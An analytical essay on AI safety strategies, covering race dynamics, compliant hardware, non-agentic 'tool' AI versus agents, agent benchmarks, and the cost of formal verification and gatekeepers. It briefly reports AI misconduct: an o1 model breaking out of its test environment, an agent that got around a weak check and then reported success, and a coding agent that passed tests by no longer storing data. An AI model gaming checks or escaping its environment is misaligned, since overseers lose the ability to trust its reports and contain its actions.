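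Cooperation in the model also depends on how likely each player thinks a mainstream accident is, and a demonstration might not change that belief. In the most favourable row of the table, V is 0.66. A player who puts the chance of an accident at 20% instead of 50% expects 0.8 from racing against a safe rival, and so will race. Both players will hold back only if each puts the chance above about 34%. A well-run electricity grid would be good evidence that the safe path works, but it would provide little evidence about how dangerous the mainstream path is.

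A higher discount rate has a similar effect. Private investors often want a higher return than the federal funds rate, and at a rate of 10% the same safe path is worth only 0.49. At a lower rate of 1%, which Dalrymple also considers, a player needs to put the chance of an accident at only about 8% to prefer holding back.

Dalrymple also makes a political assumption in the appendix, that the loser of the race on the safe path receives at least 99% of what the winner receives. This follows from defining a safe design as one that serves many countries. Companies and states rarely share the gains from a strategic technology so evenly, and a player who expected a much smaller share would have more reason to race. The model also has only two players. If a third races while they cooperate, both are in the position of the lone safe player, who very probably loses.

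Dalrymple planned joint workshops, research visits and information-sharing to prepare for cooperation, particularly with countries whose citizens Britain exempts from security vetting for sensitive research, a group that excludes China. The programme would also publish its modelling language and proof checker as open-source software, so that countries could eventually verify that each other's AI systems complied with internationally agreed norms. Rivals could then rely partly on mathematical proof instead of trust. But a certificate covers only the system a country submits, so the country could still have another in a secret data centre. The countries would also have to agree on the norms first.

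Dalrymple is open about the need for cooperation, which is the aim of the whole theory of change. But Dalrymple puts the assumption of near-equal sharing in an appendix and doesn't explain who would make the winner share.

### Who would require the chips

Tegmark and Omohundro start from a distrust of regulation. They saw "little indication" that the AI rules governments were drafting in 2023 would withstand competitive pressure and prevent the creation of AGI. They also worried about openly available models. When Meta gave academic researchers access to a powerful language model, someone leaked it within a week, and an anonymous hacker gave another open model the goal of destroying humanity. In their view, normal political and corporate processes cannot stop such leaks and misuse.

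Tegmark and Omohundro propose physical limits instead of legal deterrence. A person who breaks a law may escape punishment, but a provably compliant chip would not run a forbidden program, so nobody would need a court to deter its owner. They compare this protection to a law of physics.

A chip has this effect only if the dangerous program cannot run on other hardware, so the scheme also needs regulation. Tegmark and Omohundro compare it to drug approval, where a company must satisfy government-appointed experts before it can sell a drug. Society would agree on safety standards for AI, and all suppliers of sufficiently powerful hardware "would be mandated" to make that hardware reject code without a proof of compliance. Tegmark and Omohundro call for global standards but do not name the body that would issue the mandate.

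Chip companies are unlikely to adopt the restriction on their own, because many customers would prefer a chip that runs anything. Governments of countries that make or buy advanced chips would have to mandate it. If one chip-making country refused, its factories could attract every customer who wanted unrestricted hardware. The mandate would then face the same competitive pressure that Tegmark and Omohundro expect to defeat regulation.

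Compliant chips could still make regulation much more effective. A rule on AI works only if people agree on it, apply it to everyone and catch those who break it. The chips would automate much of the detection, which is hard when anyone can copy a model. Governments might also find it easier to supervise the factories that make advanced chips than everyone who writes or downloads AI software. But the chips would not help people agree on the rule.

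Tegmark and Omohundro would first secure nuclear weapons and dangerous biological laboratories, then AI chips and their factories and supply chains. They note that controlling the chip sector could also limit how fast frontier AI advances.

Tegmark and Omohundro list "provably compliant governance" among the problems still to solve, and they warn that no amount of technical safety work will be enough if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its national government. One remedy they suggest is a network of provable contracts that would make participants bear the cost of harm they do to others. They think such networks could remove social dilemmas entirely, including the prisoner's dilemma. This seems too optimistic, because the developers who do the most harm would have the most to gain by staying outside the network.

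Tegmark and Omohundro state that suppliers would be under a mandate. But they present proof as the answer to regulation's weakness, and a reader could easily miss that this answer itself relies on regulating hardware worldwide.

### The question that Conjecture's readers asked

In the 2023 announcement, Conjecture justified its secrecy by saying that other developers were racing, but it did not explain how the race would end. It also conceded that cognitive emulation was a slower path to AGI. Yet it planned to end the dangerous period before the first AGI arrived, so a slower developer would have to finish before the faster ones.

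Conjecture's plan appears to need either a large technical surprise or a slowdown by everyone else. Conjecture did not need to build AGI first, only a system good enough to speed up safety research. But a developer using ordinary methods would probably build an equally useful system sooner, and could then go on to build more capable ones.

Orpheus16 and NicholasKees (2023) raised this gap within weeks in *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal*. They asked whether the design could compete with systems that rely on "Magic", Conjecture's word for computation that works without anyone understanding how, and whether the plan would work only with "ambitious global coordination", such as a government ban on using Magic to train AI. Connor Leahy, who runs Conjecture, replied that the company planned to answer in a follow-up post in the next couple of weeks. Another reader later asked whether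 it still planned to.

According to a former Conjecture intern, cognitive emulation presupposes enough international governance to stop anyone from building a competitive but unsafe system elsewhere, rather than trying to keep the safety tax low enough for competing laboratories to accept. Members of the company commented on a draft of the intern's account, but the intern was reconstructing Conjecture's thinking and did not speak for the company. The intern's reading fits the announcement better than the alternative, that a deliberately limited and slower system would win customers from unlimited ones. It also fits Conjecture's support at the time for placing advanced AI development under a single international body.

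Without such governance, the project might even make the race worse. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal*, a critical reply to *Cognitive Emulation*, raises the possibility that news of a successful new architecture would lead others to copy it without the same caution. It asks whether the design would be safer AI or "just another horse entering the race". Secrecy reduces the risk of copying, but it also forces outsiders to take Conjecture's word that the system is safe.

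Conjecture's later writing more clearly implies a need for outside restraint. In its July 2023 introduction, Conjecture stated that there is no safe way to scale autonomous black-box systems to superintelligence. If that is true, every developer has to be kept from doing so, but Conjecture didn't propose a way to do this in the introduction. These technical documents are less explicit about the need for restraint than those of the other three projects, although the company campaigned openly for strict regulation.

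By the end of 2024 its founders were discussing politics and design together. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) blame technology companies for the defeat of SB-1047, a Californian bill they describe as a modest measure to create liability when AI causes more than $500 million in damage. They reject the idea that AI's harms are merely the result of incentives, and point to companies that hire lobbyists to keep regulation away. If they are right, a political campaign could supply the precondition their design lacks. But a company that expects a rule to reduce its sales has a reason to lobby against it, so the campaign would have to overcome the same incentives as the design.

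## What an AI loses when it cannot act as an agent

The larger the safety tax, the harder those incentives are to overcome. For a non-agentic design such as Scientist AI, the tax is whatever the system loses because it cannot act for itself. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such systems lose a great deal. "Tool AI" is an older term for a non-agentic AI that informs people and leaves them to act. Holden Karnofsky, who introduced the term in 2011, gave the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and lets the driver decide whether to take it.

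Gwern argues that an AI that cannot act as an agent has two disadvantages. People have to approve or carry out what it recommends, which takes time and money. It also cannot choose its own data, computations and experiments, so it may understand the world less well. The first disadvantage makes the AI slower and more expensive to use, but only the second limits its intelligence.

### The execution cost

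Gwern starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about processes with a slow step. If a person accounts for a share h of the total time, even an infinitely fast AI can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most

1 / h

If a human supervisor causes half the delay in a trading algorithm's decisions, a faster algorithm can at most double the speed of those decisions. As the AI gets faster, the supervisor accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay, so removing the supervisor becomes more valuable. A firm might eventually prefer an AI that is worse in many respects but needs no supervisor.

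Suppose a system proposes 1,000 steps a day and a person needs two minutes to approve each one. Approving them all takes about 33 hours of human time a day, which is more than four people can provide in eight-hour shifts. The system's owner can keep up by hiring a fifth reviewer if the steps are independent. But if each step depends on the result of the one before, nobody can judge a step until the previous one has finished, so the 1,000 steps take at least 33 hours however many people the owner hires.

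The owner could have people review only the riskiest 5% of steps, which would cut the work to 100 minutes a day. But the system would then take the other 950 steps without human review, making it a supervised agent rather than a tool.

Human approval can also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves that several programs suggested. By Gwern's account, from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick. Gwern sees a similar drift in drone warfare, where pressure to keep up is leading human overseers to approve decisions without real review. This affects safety as well as cost, because a tool AI is no safer than the people who decide how to use its answers.

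### The learning cost

The loss in learning is less obvious, and Gwern considers it more important. Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest temperature at which a reaction starts, and knows only that it is a whole number of degrees from 1 to 1,000. If the chemist tests 500 degrees first, and then the middle of the remaining range each time, ten tests are always enough. Picking temperatures at random would take about 1,500 tests on average. Doubling the number of possible temperatures would add only one test to the first method but would double the number needed for the second.

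Gwern finds choices to make at every level of machine learning. A network can choose which parts of an image to examine closely and how long to work on a hard question. During training, it can choose which examples to study next. Software can choose the network's design. A system can also run experiments outside the computer, and some skills seem hard to learn without them. A record of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system trained only on that record would have no success to learn from. An agent could try its best guess, see how close it came and try again.

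Gwern gives the example of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. It first learned to predict moves in records of human games, which brought it to about professional level. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, partly because this let it explore positions that had never come up in human games.

A short proof also shows that the best possible agent is at least as good as the best possible tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. This may not hold for the systems people actually build, because developers have limited data and computing power, and an agent has to use some of both to learn when to act. Gwern concedes this, and also calls reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions, "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". Today's language models get much of their knowledge from predicting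 a fixed body of text.

A bigger problem is that Gwern's argument defines agency too broadly. A network that decides which corner of a photograph to examine is taking an action in his sense, but the choice affects nothing outside the computer. Bengio and colleagues can allow most such choices. Scientist AI's training excludes feedback from the world, but they note that a developer could still use reinforcement learning to tune the training settings, because the tuner affects only what is inside the machine. A Scientist AI could likewise spend longer on hard questions, but it could not learn to grip a cup by trial and error or learn which answers get results.

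AlphaGo falls somewhere in between. Its training games took place inside a computer, so it became superhuman at Go without acting in the outside world, but it did so by learning to win. The method also needed a perfect simulator. A program can play millions of games of Go because the rules are complete and exact, and nobody has such rules for a disease or an economy.

Some critics doubt that developers can keep an AI's useful choices without also giving it goals. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective. Its examples include o1, an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. This evidence is a reason for concern about models that learn by completing tasks, but it is weaker for a system that learns only to give accurate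 probabilities, because nobody has yet trained one at a comparable scale.

### Science without agents

The learning cost would be serious if a non-agentic system could not choose experiments, since experiments are how science gets past its existing data. Bengio and colleagues reply that choosing an experiment is a calculation, and that a system can do it without acting. The system looks for the experiment with the highest expected information gain:

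expected information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the result

In the chemist's problem, 1,000 temperatures are equally likely, so the uncertainty is log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97 bits. A test at 500 degrees leaves 500 possibilities whatever the result, which reduces the uncertainty to 8.97 bits, a gain of 1 bit. A test at 900 degrees has a 90% chance of leaving 900 possibilities and a 10% chance of leaving 100, so the average uncertainty afterwards is about 9.50 bits and the gain is only 0.47 bits. The test at 500 degrees is therefore the better choice, and working this out requires only the current probabilities.

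Real experiments have too many possible results for an exact calculation, so Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to estimate the information gain. The Scientist AI generates the training examples. It picks a candidate experiment, samples a theory according to the weight it currently gives each one, simulates the result that theory predicts, and calculates how informative the result would be. A second network learns to propose experiments, favouring those with a high estimated gain. People carry out or simulate the proposed experiments, add the results to the data, and start the cycle again.

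This removes much of the learning disadvantage. The ten well-chosen tests are just as informative if a technician runs them, though running them takes the technician's time.

Using a non-agentic AI to propose experiments also brings back some of the agency the design was supposed to remove. A network that favours informative experiments has a preference, and tampering with the measuring equipment might look like an easy way to satisfy it. To address this risk, Bengio and colleagues propose to exclude such tampering from the permitted experiments, treat the AI's own computations as outside the world it models, and have a guardrail check each proposal for danger. The research cycle also resembles the loop that turns a predictor into an agent, except that people carry out the actions. It differs because the system seeks knowledge rather than some outcome in the world, and because people can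 refuse its proposals, though they may rarely do so if they have 1,000 to review each day.

### What agents can do now

The value of agency to customers has risen quickly. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 real freelance projects, such as product designs, animations and architectural drawings. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. AI agents received the same brief and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects.

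By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Part of the rise comes from a better setup for the agents. In the July tests, each agent had a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. The professionals' work had cost $633 on average.

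A system that only answers questions could finish few of these projects alone. It could tell a designer how to model a ring, but the designer would still have to build the model. The loss from giving up agency on this kind of work was very small in October 2025 and has since become large.

Even checking the work takes some agency. In the July tests, GPT-5.5 delivered a polished picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, and a crude 3D model that did not match it. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. The Center attributes the gap to the AI judge's poor command of professional software. A non-agentic judge could not open the files at all, so it would depend on whatever evidence someone else chose to give it.

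The index is weaker evidence about whole jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that its projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could replace a profession. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

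Evidence about how much less an AI learns when it cannot act has to come from research tasks rather than freelance work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models choose experiments. Its eight tasks come from AI research, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The model being tested, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A separate AI, the Coder, writes the program, runs it and reports the result, and the Researcher then decides what to try next. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and 120 hours in total.

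Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same Coder and limits. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard. If a model needs 10 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 20, it is twice as efficient. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

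These tasks suit AI because the Researcher can tell from a quick, reliable score whether each change helped. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. They also examined 540 of the models' final submissions for new ideas. Every component already appeared in the existing literature, as did every component of the human experts' submissions. So far, the agents' advantage is that they search efficiently among known methods, much as the chemist does by testing 500 degrees first.

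### Evidence on agents against non-agents

None of these results compares an agent with an equally trained non-agent. The Remote Labor Index and TasteVal both compare agents with people. A direct test would train two systems with the same data and computing power, one to act and the other only to predict, and give both the same problems. People would carry out the predictor's suggestions.

One experiment in TasteVal comes fairly close to measuring what an AI loses when it cannot act as an agent. Jaffe and Sherburn compared Claude Opus 4.8 doing everything itself, including writing and running the code, with the same model acting only as Researcher. Its efficiency was 0.80 when it did everything and 0.84 when it only proposed experiments. The difference is well within chance, and the uncertainty is wide enough that dividing the labour could have lowered efficiency by about 30% or raised it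 by about 67%.

This is mildly encouraging for non-agentic science, since it suggests that a system can choose experiments well without running them itself. But the Researcher was still an agent. It pursued a high score over many steps, kept notes and could cancel an experiment that was going badly. Even with another AI doing the practical work, the division of labour raised the average cost of an attempt from $101 to $190, and human programmers would have raised it much further. Jaffe and Sherburn value an expert's time at $119 an hour, so the 33 hours of daily approvals in the earlier example would cost about $4,000.

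Another part of TasteVal tests prediction without action. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments, together with the earlier results from the same attempts, and asked them to predict each score. The best models' errors are now about halfway between the error from simply guessing that the score will not change and the smallest error that random variation allows. At the current rate, models would close 90% of the gap between those two errors by about October 2030. A researcher with an accurate predictor can skip experiments whose results are already clear, so this skill could make up for some of the lost learning without any agency.

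A further comparison takes away a model's tools. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult academic questions, and R&D World, a trade magazine, lists the scores of three models with and without tools:

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% |

The models keep between 79% and 88% of their scores when they lose their tools, so most of their ability on questions with short answers does not depend on acting while they answer. But these models had already learned from tasks in which they could act, and removing their tools does not undo that training. A system trained only to predict might do worse, or it might do better because its developers had used all their computing power on prediction. The loss from never learning through action could still be anywhere from negligible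 to large.

### Work that can wait for people

The execution cost is easier to estimate, because it depends mostly on how long the rest of the work takes. If a person spends two minutes approving each step, removing the person has very different effects on different kinds of work. The times here are illustrative:

| Step | Time without approval | Increase in speed if nobody has to approve |
|---|---|---|
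| Laboratory experiment | 1 day | 0.1% |
| Training run for a small AI model | 2 hours | 1.7% |
| Changing and testing a program | 1 minute | 3 times as fast |
| Responding to one move in a cyberattack | 1 second | 121 times as fast |

Much of science suits a non-agentic system. If cells take a week to grow, the time a biologist spends reading the system's proposal hardly matters, and laboratories already employ people to run experiments. The main exception is research done entirely on computers, including AI research, where an agent can write and run the experiment itself but a non-agentic system needs a programmer.

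Non-agentic AI also suits forecasting and advice, because neither requires it to act. A forecast is complete once the system gives a probability, and a doctor who asks for a second opinion intends to treat the patient personally. The system may miss facts that an agent would have looked for, but it can identify which facts would most reduce its uncertainty, and a person can find them.

Non-agentic AI is poorly suited to long software tasks. A programmer changes the code, runs it, reads the error and changes it again, perhaps hundreds of times, and each change depends on the last result. A non-agentic system could suggest every change, but a person would have to apply them and report back, and would be the slowest part of the process. The Scientist AI design adds a further difficulty because it keeps no memory between questions, so the person or some other software would have to keep track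 of the whole project. The obvious shortcut is to automate the cycle of changing and running the code, and competition gives the system's owner a reason to do so, but that turns the predictor into an agent.

Fast cyber defence is even harder for a non-agentic system. An attacker that makes one move a second makes 120 moves in the two minutes a defender takes to read one proposal. The system could find weaknesses in advance and recommend repairs for people to approve when they are ready, but once an attack is under way, something has to respond without waiting for a person.

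## What formal guarantees cost

A gatekeeper avoids the wait for human approval because a program checks each action. Its safety tax includes the work of writing the specification, building the world model and finding the proof. Once the system is running, its owner also gives up every useful action that nobody has proved safe. For the water tank, the specification, world model and proof took only a few lines. The controller switches the heater off at 78 degrees although the limit is 80, so the owner gives up at most 2 degrees of warmth.

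AI has recently made proofs far easier to produce. It has helped less with specifications and world models, which largely determine how many useful actions the owner has to give up for a guarantee.

### Proofs written by hand

The usual example of how much work formal verification has taken is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do). It has 8,700 lines of C. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the proof that this code meets its specification takes about 165,000 lines, and the whole project about 200,000. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the work at 20 person-years, or about half a working day per line of code.

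After the seL4 team had verified their kernel, they added one feature, and verifying the kernel again took about a person-year. A study of seL4 and other large projects suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves, so a specification ten times as long would need a proof a hundred times as long.

This work did improve security. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, ran a programme called HACMS that put formally verified components, including seL4, into real vehicles. Red teams, which attack a system as an enemy would, then tried to break in. In the second version of *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports that the verified components held up under sustained attack, even on a manned helicopter. This is better evidence than the proofs alone, because the attackers could look for mistakes in the proofs' assumptions. But the proofs covered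 software components, not the helicopter's ability to stay in the air.

### Proofs written by AI

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and was 85 times as long as the whole seL4 project. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Five days after the release, the proof had a version of only 76,000 lines, which Rubinstein (2026) confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

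Language models are well suited to writing proofs because their mistakes there do little harm. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that if a model writes nonsense, the proof checker will reject it and the model can try again. A proof's length also matters much less, since nobody has to read it.

Software verification has changed in the same way. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix kernel of 6,657 lines. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of code, compared with 23 for seL4. Yet the project took 102 days, including the time to build the method. If both researchers worked on it throughout, that is a little over half a person-year. They have since translated the whole proof from Rocq to Lean, another proof language.

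The comparison with seL4 is loose because the two projects proved different things about different kernels. But the drop in cost is consistent with *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified, and puts the drop at roughly 20 to 40 times. For cryptographic code, *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) gives an average cost of a few dollars per line. At $3 a line, a program as long as seL4 would cost about $26,000, compared with $3 million for 20 person-years at $150,000 each.

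Large companies now verify software that people actually use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents verified the core cryptography of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions.

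Each result is narrower than its headline suggests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the limits of Anthropic's proofs, and EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) does the same for the Signal verification. The 180-million-line figure comes from Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

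| Software | What the proof covers | Lines of proof | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| xv6 | Which outputs are allowed for certain commands; the kernel's internal rules | 1.6 million | Whether the machine ever responds; leaks between programs |
| 123 libraries | No crashes from 239 starting points, for inputs under 64 MB | 180 million | Whether the output is correct |
| Signal | Selected guarantees for one-to-one messaging | Over 3 million (DeepMind) or about 6.5 million (EconoTimes) | The rest of Signal's code library |

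People still have to check what an AI has proved. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. The post recommends extra tests for any AI-written Lean code and notes that Lean's own checker recently had a bug. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes an agent that got around a weak check and then reported success. These tests take little work compared with 20 person-years.

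If proof length still grows with the square of the specification's length, and cost is proportional to proof length, then making proofs 20 to 40 times cheaper would let the same budget cover a specification only about 4.5 to 6.3 times as long.

### Writing down what should not happen

Of the four difficulties with formal guarantees, the Riemann hypothesis presented only one, which was finding the proof. Mathematicians already knew exactly what they had to prove: every zero of a certain function, apart from some known exceptions, has a real part of one half. This can be stated in a few lines of Lean. It needs no world model, because the definitions fully determine the function, and proving it doesn't require giving up any useful actions.

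Some software comes close to this. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, describes lean-zip, a data compression program with one essential requirement. For all data d,

decompress(compress(d)) = d

Another requirement that engineers can reuse for almost any program is that it never crashes. Anthropic's libraries came with fuzz tests, which feed a program many random inputs and watch for crashes, so the company already had a property to prove.

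Most requirements are harder to write down completely. Lorica also mentions a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the database passed its tests. *The Prover Is the Judge* includes a verified encoder that worked for only one of its possible settings, because nobody had specified the others. Even the main xv6 theorem would be true of a machine that never printed anything, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the system to check that it responded. They also had to do much of the design themselves, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

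"Do no serious harm" is much further from an exact statement. Suppose an AI that runs an electricity grid cuts off one district for two hours to prevent a citywide blackout, and a patient's home ventilator stops. If the blackout would have spared that house, the AI has harmed someone who would otherwise have been safe. A specification that forbids the cut protects the patient but lets the blackout happen, while one that permits it must define how many people the cut has to protect and how sure the AI must be that a blackout is coming.

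More computing power cannot settle these questions, because they are about who should bear a risk. Ammann's 2026 plan for Safeguarded AI includes research on how the people affected could deliberate about them. AI can help by drafting specifications and finding surprising cases the draft would allow, but people must still decide whether those cases are acceptable. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written for a company that sells formal verification, also finds that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and models.

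### What a cautious model gives up

Building a world model of a physical system takes different work from writing a proof, because much of the knowledge has to come from people or measurements. According to ARIA, one team in the Safeguarded AI programme interviewed more than 80 people in the industry as part of its work on mathematical models of medicine supply chains.

If the model leaves a quantity uncertain, the gatekeeper has to assume the worst. Suppose a power line can safely carry 1,000 megawatts, and an AI decides each hour how much cheap wind power to send along it. Some power also flows in from neighbouring networks, which the AI does not control. This extra flow is usually about 50 megawatts, so the AI could usually send 950. (All the figures are illustrative.) But suppose engineers can be sure only that the extra flow never exceeds 300 megawatts. The gatekeeper then accepts a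 proposal only if

wind power sent + 300 ≤ 1,000

and the AI can send at most 700 megawatts. The model is correct and the proof is valid, but the grid loses 250 megawatts of wind power in an ordinary hour. If gas power costs £60 more per megawatt-hour, the loss is £15,000 an hour.

Spending money on a better world model recovers much of this lost performance. If engineers can show that the extra flow exceeds 100 megawatts only in storms, and storms come on 5% of days, the gatekeeper can accept 900 megawatts on days without storms. This reduces the average loss from 250 megawatts to about 60.

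A less strict specification helps too. Suppose the extra flow follows a bell curve with a mean of 50 megawatts and a standard deviation of 40, so that it exceeds 200 megawatts in about one hour out of 11,000. If the specification allows an overload in one hour out of 10,000, the AI can send 800 megawatts. But the bell curve is now part of the world model, and it may not hold in a storm that breaks two lines at once.

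A third remedy is a backup controller. In Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, the gatekeeper lets the main controller do anything that a simpler, verified backup could still correct. Suppose the line can carry an overload for ten minutes before it overheats, and the backup can cut 200 megawatts of wind power within five minutes. The AI can now send 900 megawatts even under the most cautious model, because if the worst extra flow brought the total to 1,200, the backup would return it to 1,000 in time.

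However, refusing an action is not always safe. A power grid has to match supply to demand every second, so a gatekeeper that rejects every proposal could itself cause a blackout. This is most likely after a rare fault, when the model is least reliable and the grid most needs an unusual response.

Proofs also remain harder here than in ordinary software. Ammann warns that it may not be possible to prove directly that a neural network controller keeps the grid stable. An alternative is to train a second network to produce a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easier to check. A classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step until the system settles. For example, let x be the gap between the grid's frequency and its target, and use x² as the Lyapunov function. If the controller always reduces the gap to at most 80% of its size within a second,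 x² falls to at most 64% of its previous value. Confirming this for every possible x proves that the frequency always returns to its target, without simulation.

### Whether proofs hold outside the computer

Critics doubt that such proofs guarantee much about the physical world. Ammann's post replies to Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which argues that a guarantee can cover only a simplified and uncertain model of reality. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers had verified that the lander's software lacked certain faults, but nobody had proved that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the program.

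Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, another supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a proof, based on a computer's circuit diagram, that a program cannot change a certain memory cell. The program could still change it with a "rowhammer" attack, which rapidly changes the cells on either side and alters the protected cell through electromagnetic disturbance.

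The xv6 project gives this objection some support. Kaashoek and Zeldovich relied on the official mathematical description of the RISC-V processor design and found an error in it. Their memory model also leaves out rowhammer, so such an attack could break the kernel's guarantees even if the proof is correct. Yet a processor is one of the easiest physical things to model, because engineers design it to follow exact rules.

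Ammann's main reply is that a model can be accurate without being exact. The proof about the grid holds as long as the extra flow stays under 300 megawatts, so the model does not have to predict that flow. This answers critics who say that nobody can measure the world in enough detail. It is a weaker answer to rowhammer, because allowing a wider range for the known quantities would not have helped before anyone had discovered the attack. Now that engineers know about it, they can treat a memory cell as unreliable whenever a program changes its neighbours too often.

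Ammann relies on live monitoring and the backup to handle surprises of this kind. A commenter on Ammann's post approves of such monitoring but calls it "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That goes too far, because a guarantee that depends on a model is more useful with monitoring. But the monitoring has to detect a problem before the damage is done, which is easier for an overheating power line than for a virus.

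Yudkowsky and Soares accept that society should take justified risks and do not demand a proof of safety, but they think the risk from superintelligence is far too large to be justified. Their argument is therefore strongest against Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that proof is the only path to controllable AI. Even if they are right, a verified grid controller could still be better than an unverified one.

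Safety is harder to prove in biology. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesisers to require a proof that each product is safe. The software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann replies that one could show that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a whole body, by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair lets the virus in.

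Ammann concedes that this test is not yet possible and would block some helpful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. The test also covers only one kind of harm, since a toxin can injure someone without infecting cells. The proposal is more practical than a complete simulation, but it achieves this by guaranteeing less and blocking more.

Dickson also predicted that AI would help with proofs much sooner than with models and specifications, where help might come too late to matter. AI does now help with proofs, but the prediction about specifications was partly wrong for software, because AI agents helped Kaashoek and Zeldovich write the intermediate specifications for xv6. Ammann hopes that AI assistants will also help write models of the physical world, while people check the results. The verification results of 2026 are weak evidence for this, because they all concern software.

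Hatfield-Dodds also raises the problem of lost performance. Even a small language model has billions of parameters, far too many for current tools to analyze. Developers could write and verify ordinary software instead, but he doubts it would match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Tegmark and Omohundro aim to close this gap by having AI rewrite a network's knowledge as verified code. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark conjectures that AI will be able to extract a growing share of that knowledge as it becomes more intelligent.

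In tests that Tegmark reports, a person supplied the specification and AI wrote both the program and the proof. The AI succeeded in 27% of cases in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, and later models are much stronger. But the person could already state what each program should do. Nobody has a comparable specification for recognising a face or judging an essay, so these results are weak evidence of how much of a neural network's skill would remain after translation into verified code.

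### The safety tax by domain

The tax thus varies enormously with the task:

| Domain | Specification | World model | Proof | Useful actions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression and cryptography | Mostly short and exact | A processor | A few dollars per line for some code | Almost none |
| Operating systems | Long, with much human design | Processor, memory and devices | Months, with AI | Few |
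| Power grids | Physical limits and choices about risk | Measurements and expert knowledge | Hard for neural networks | Many if the model is crude |
| DNA synthesis | Covers only some kinds of harm | Much of the biology is unknown | Impossible without a better model | Some medicines |
| General assistants | Nobody has a complete one | Would have to include human behaviour | Impossible without the other two | Most |

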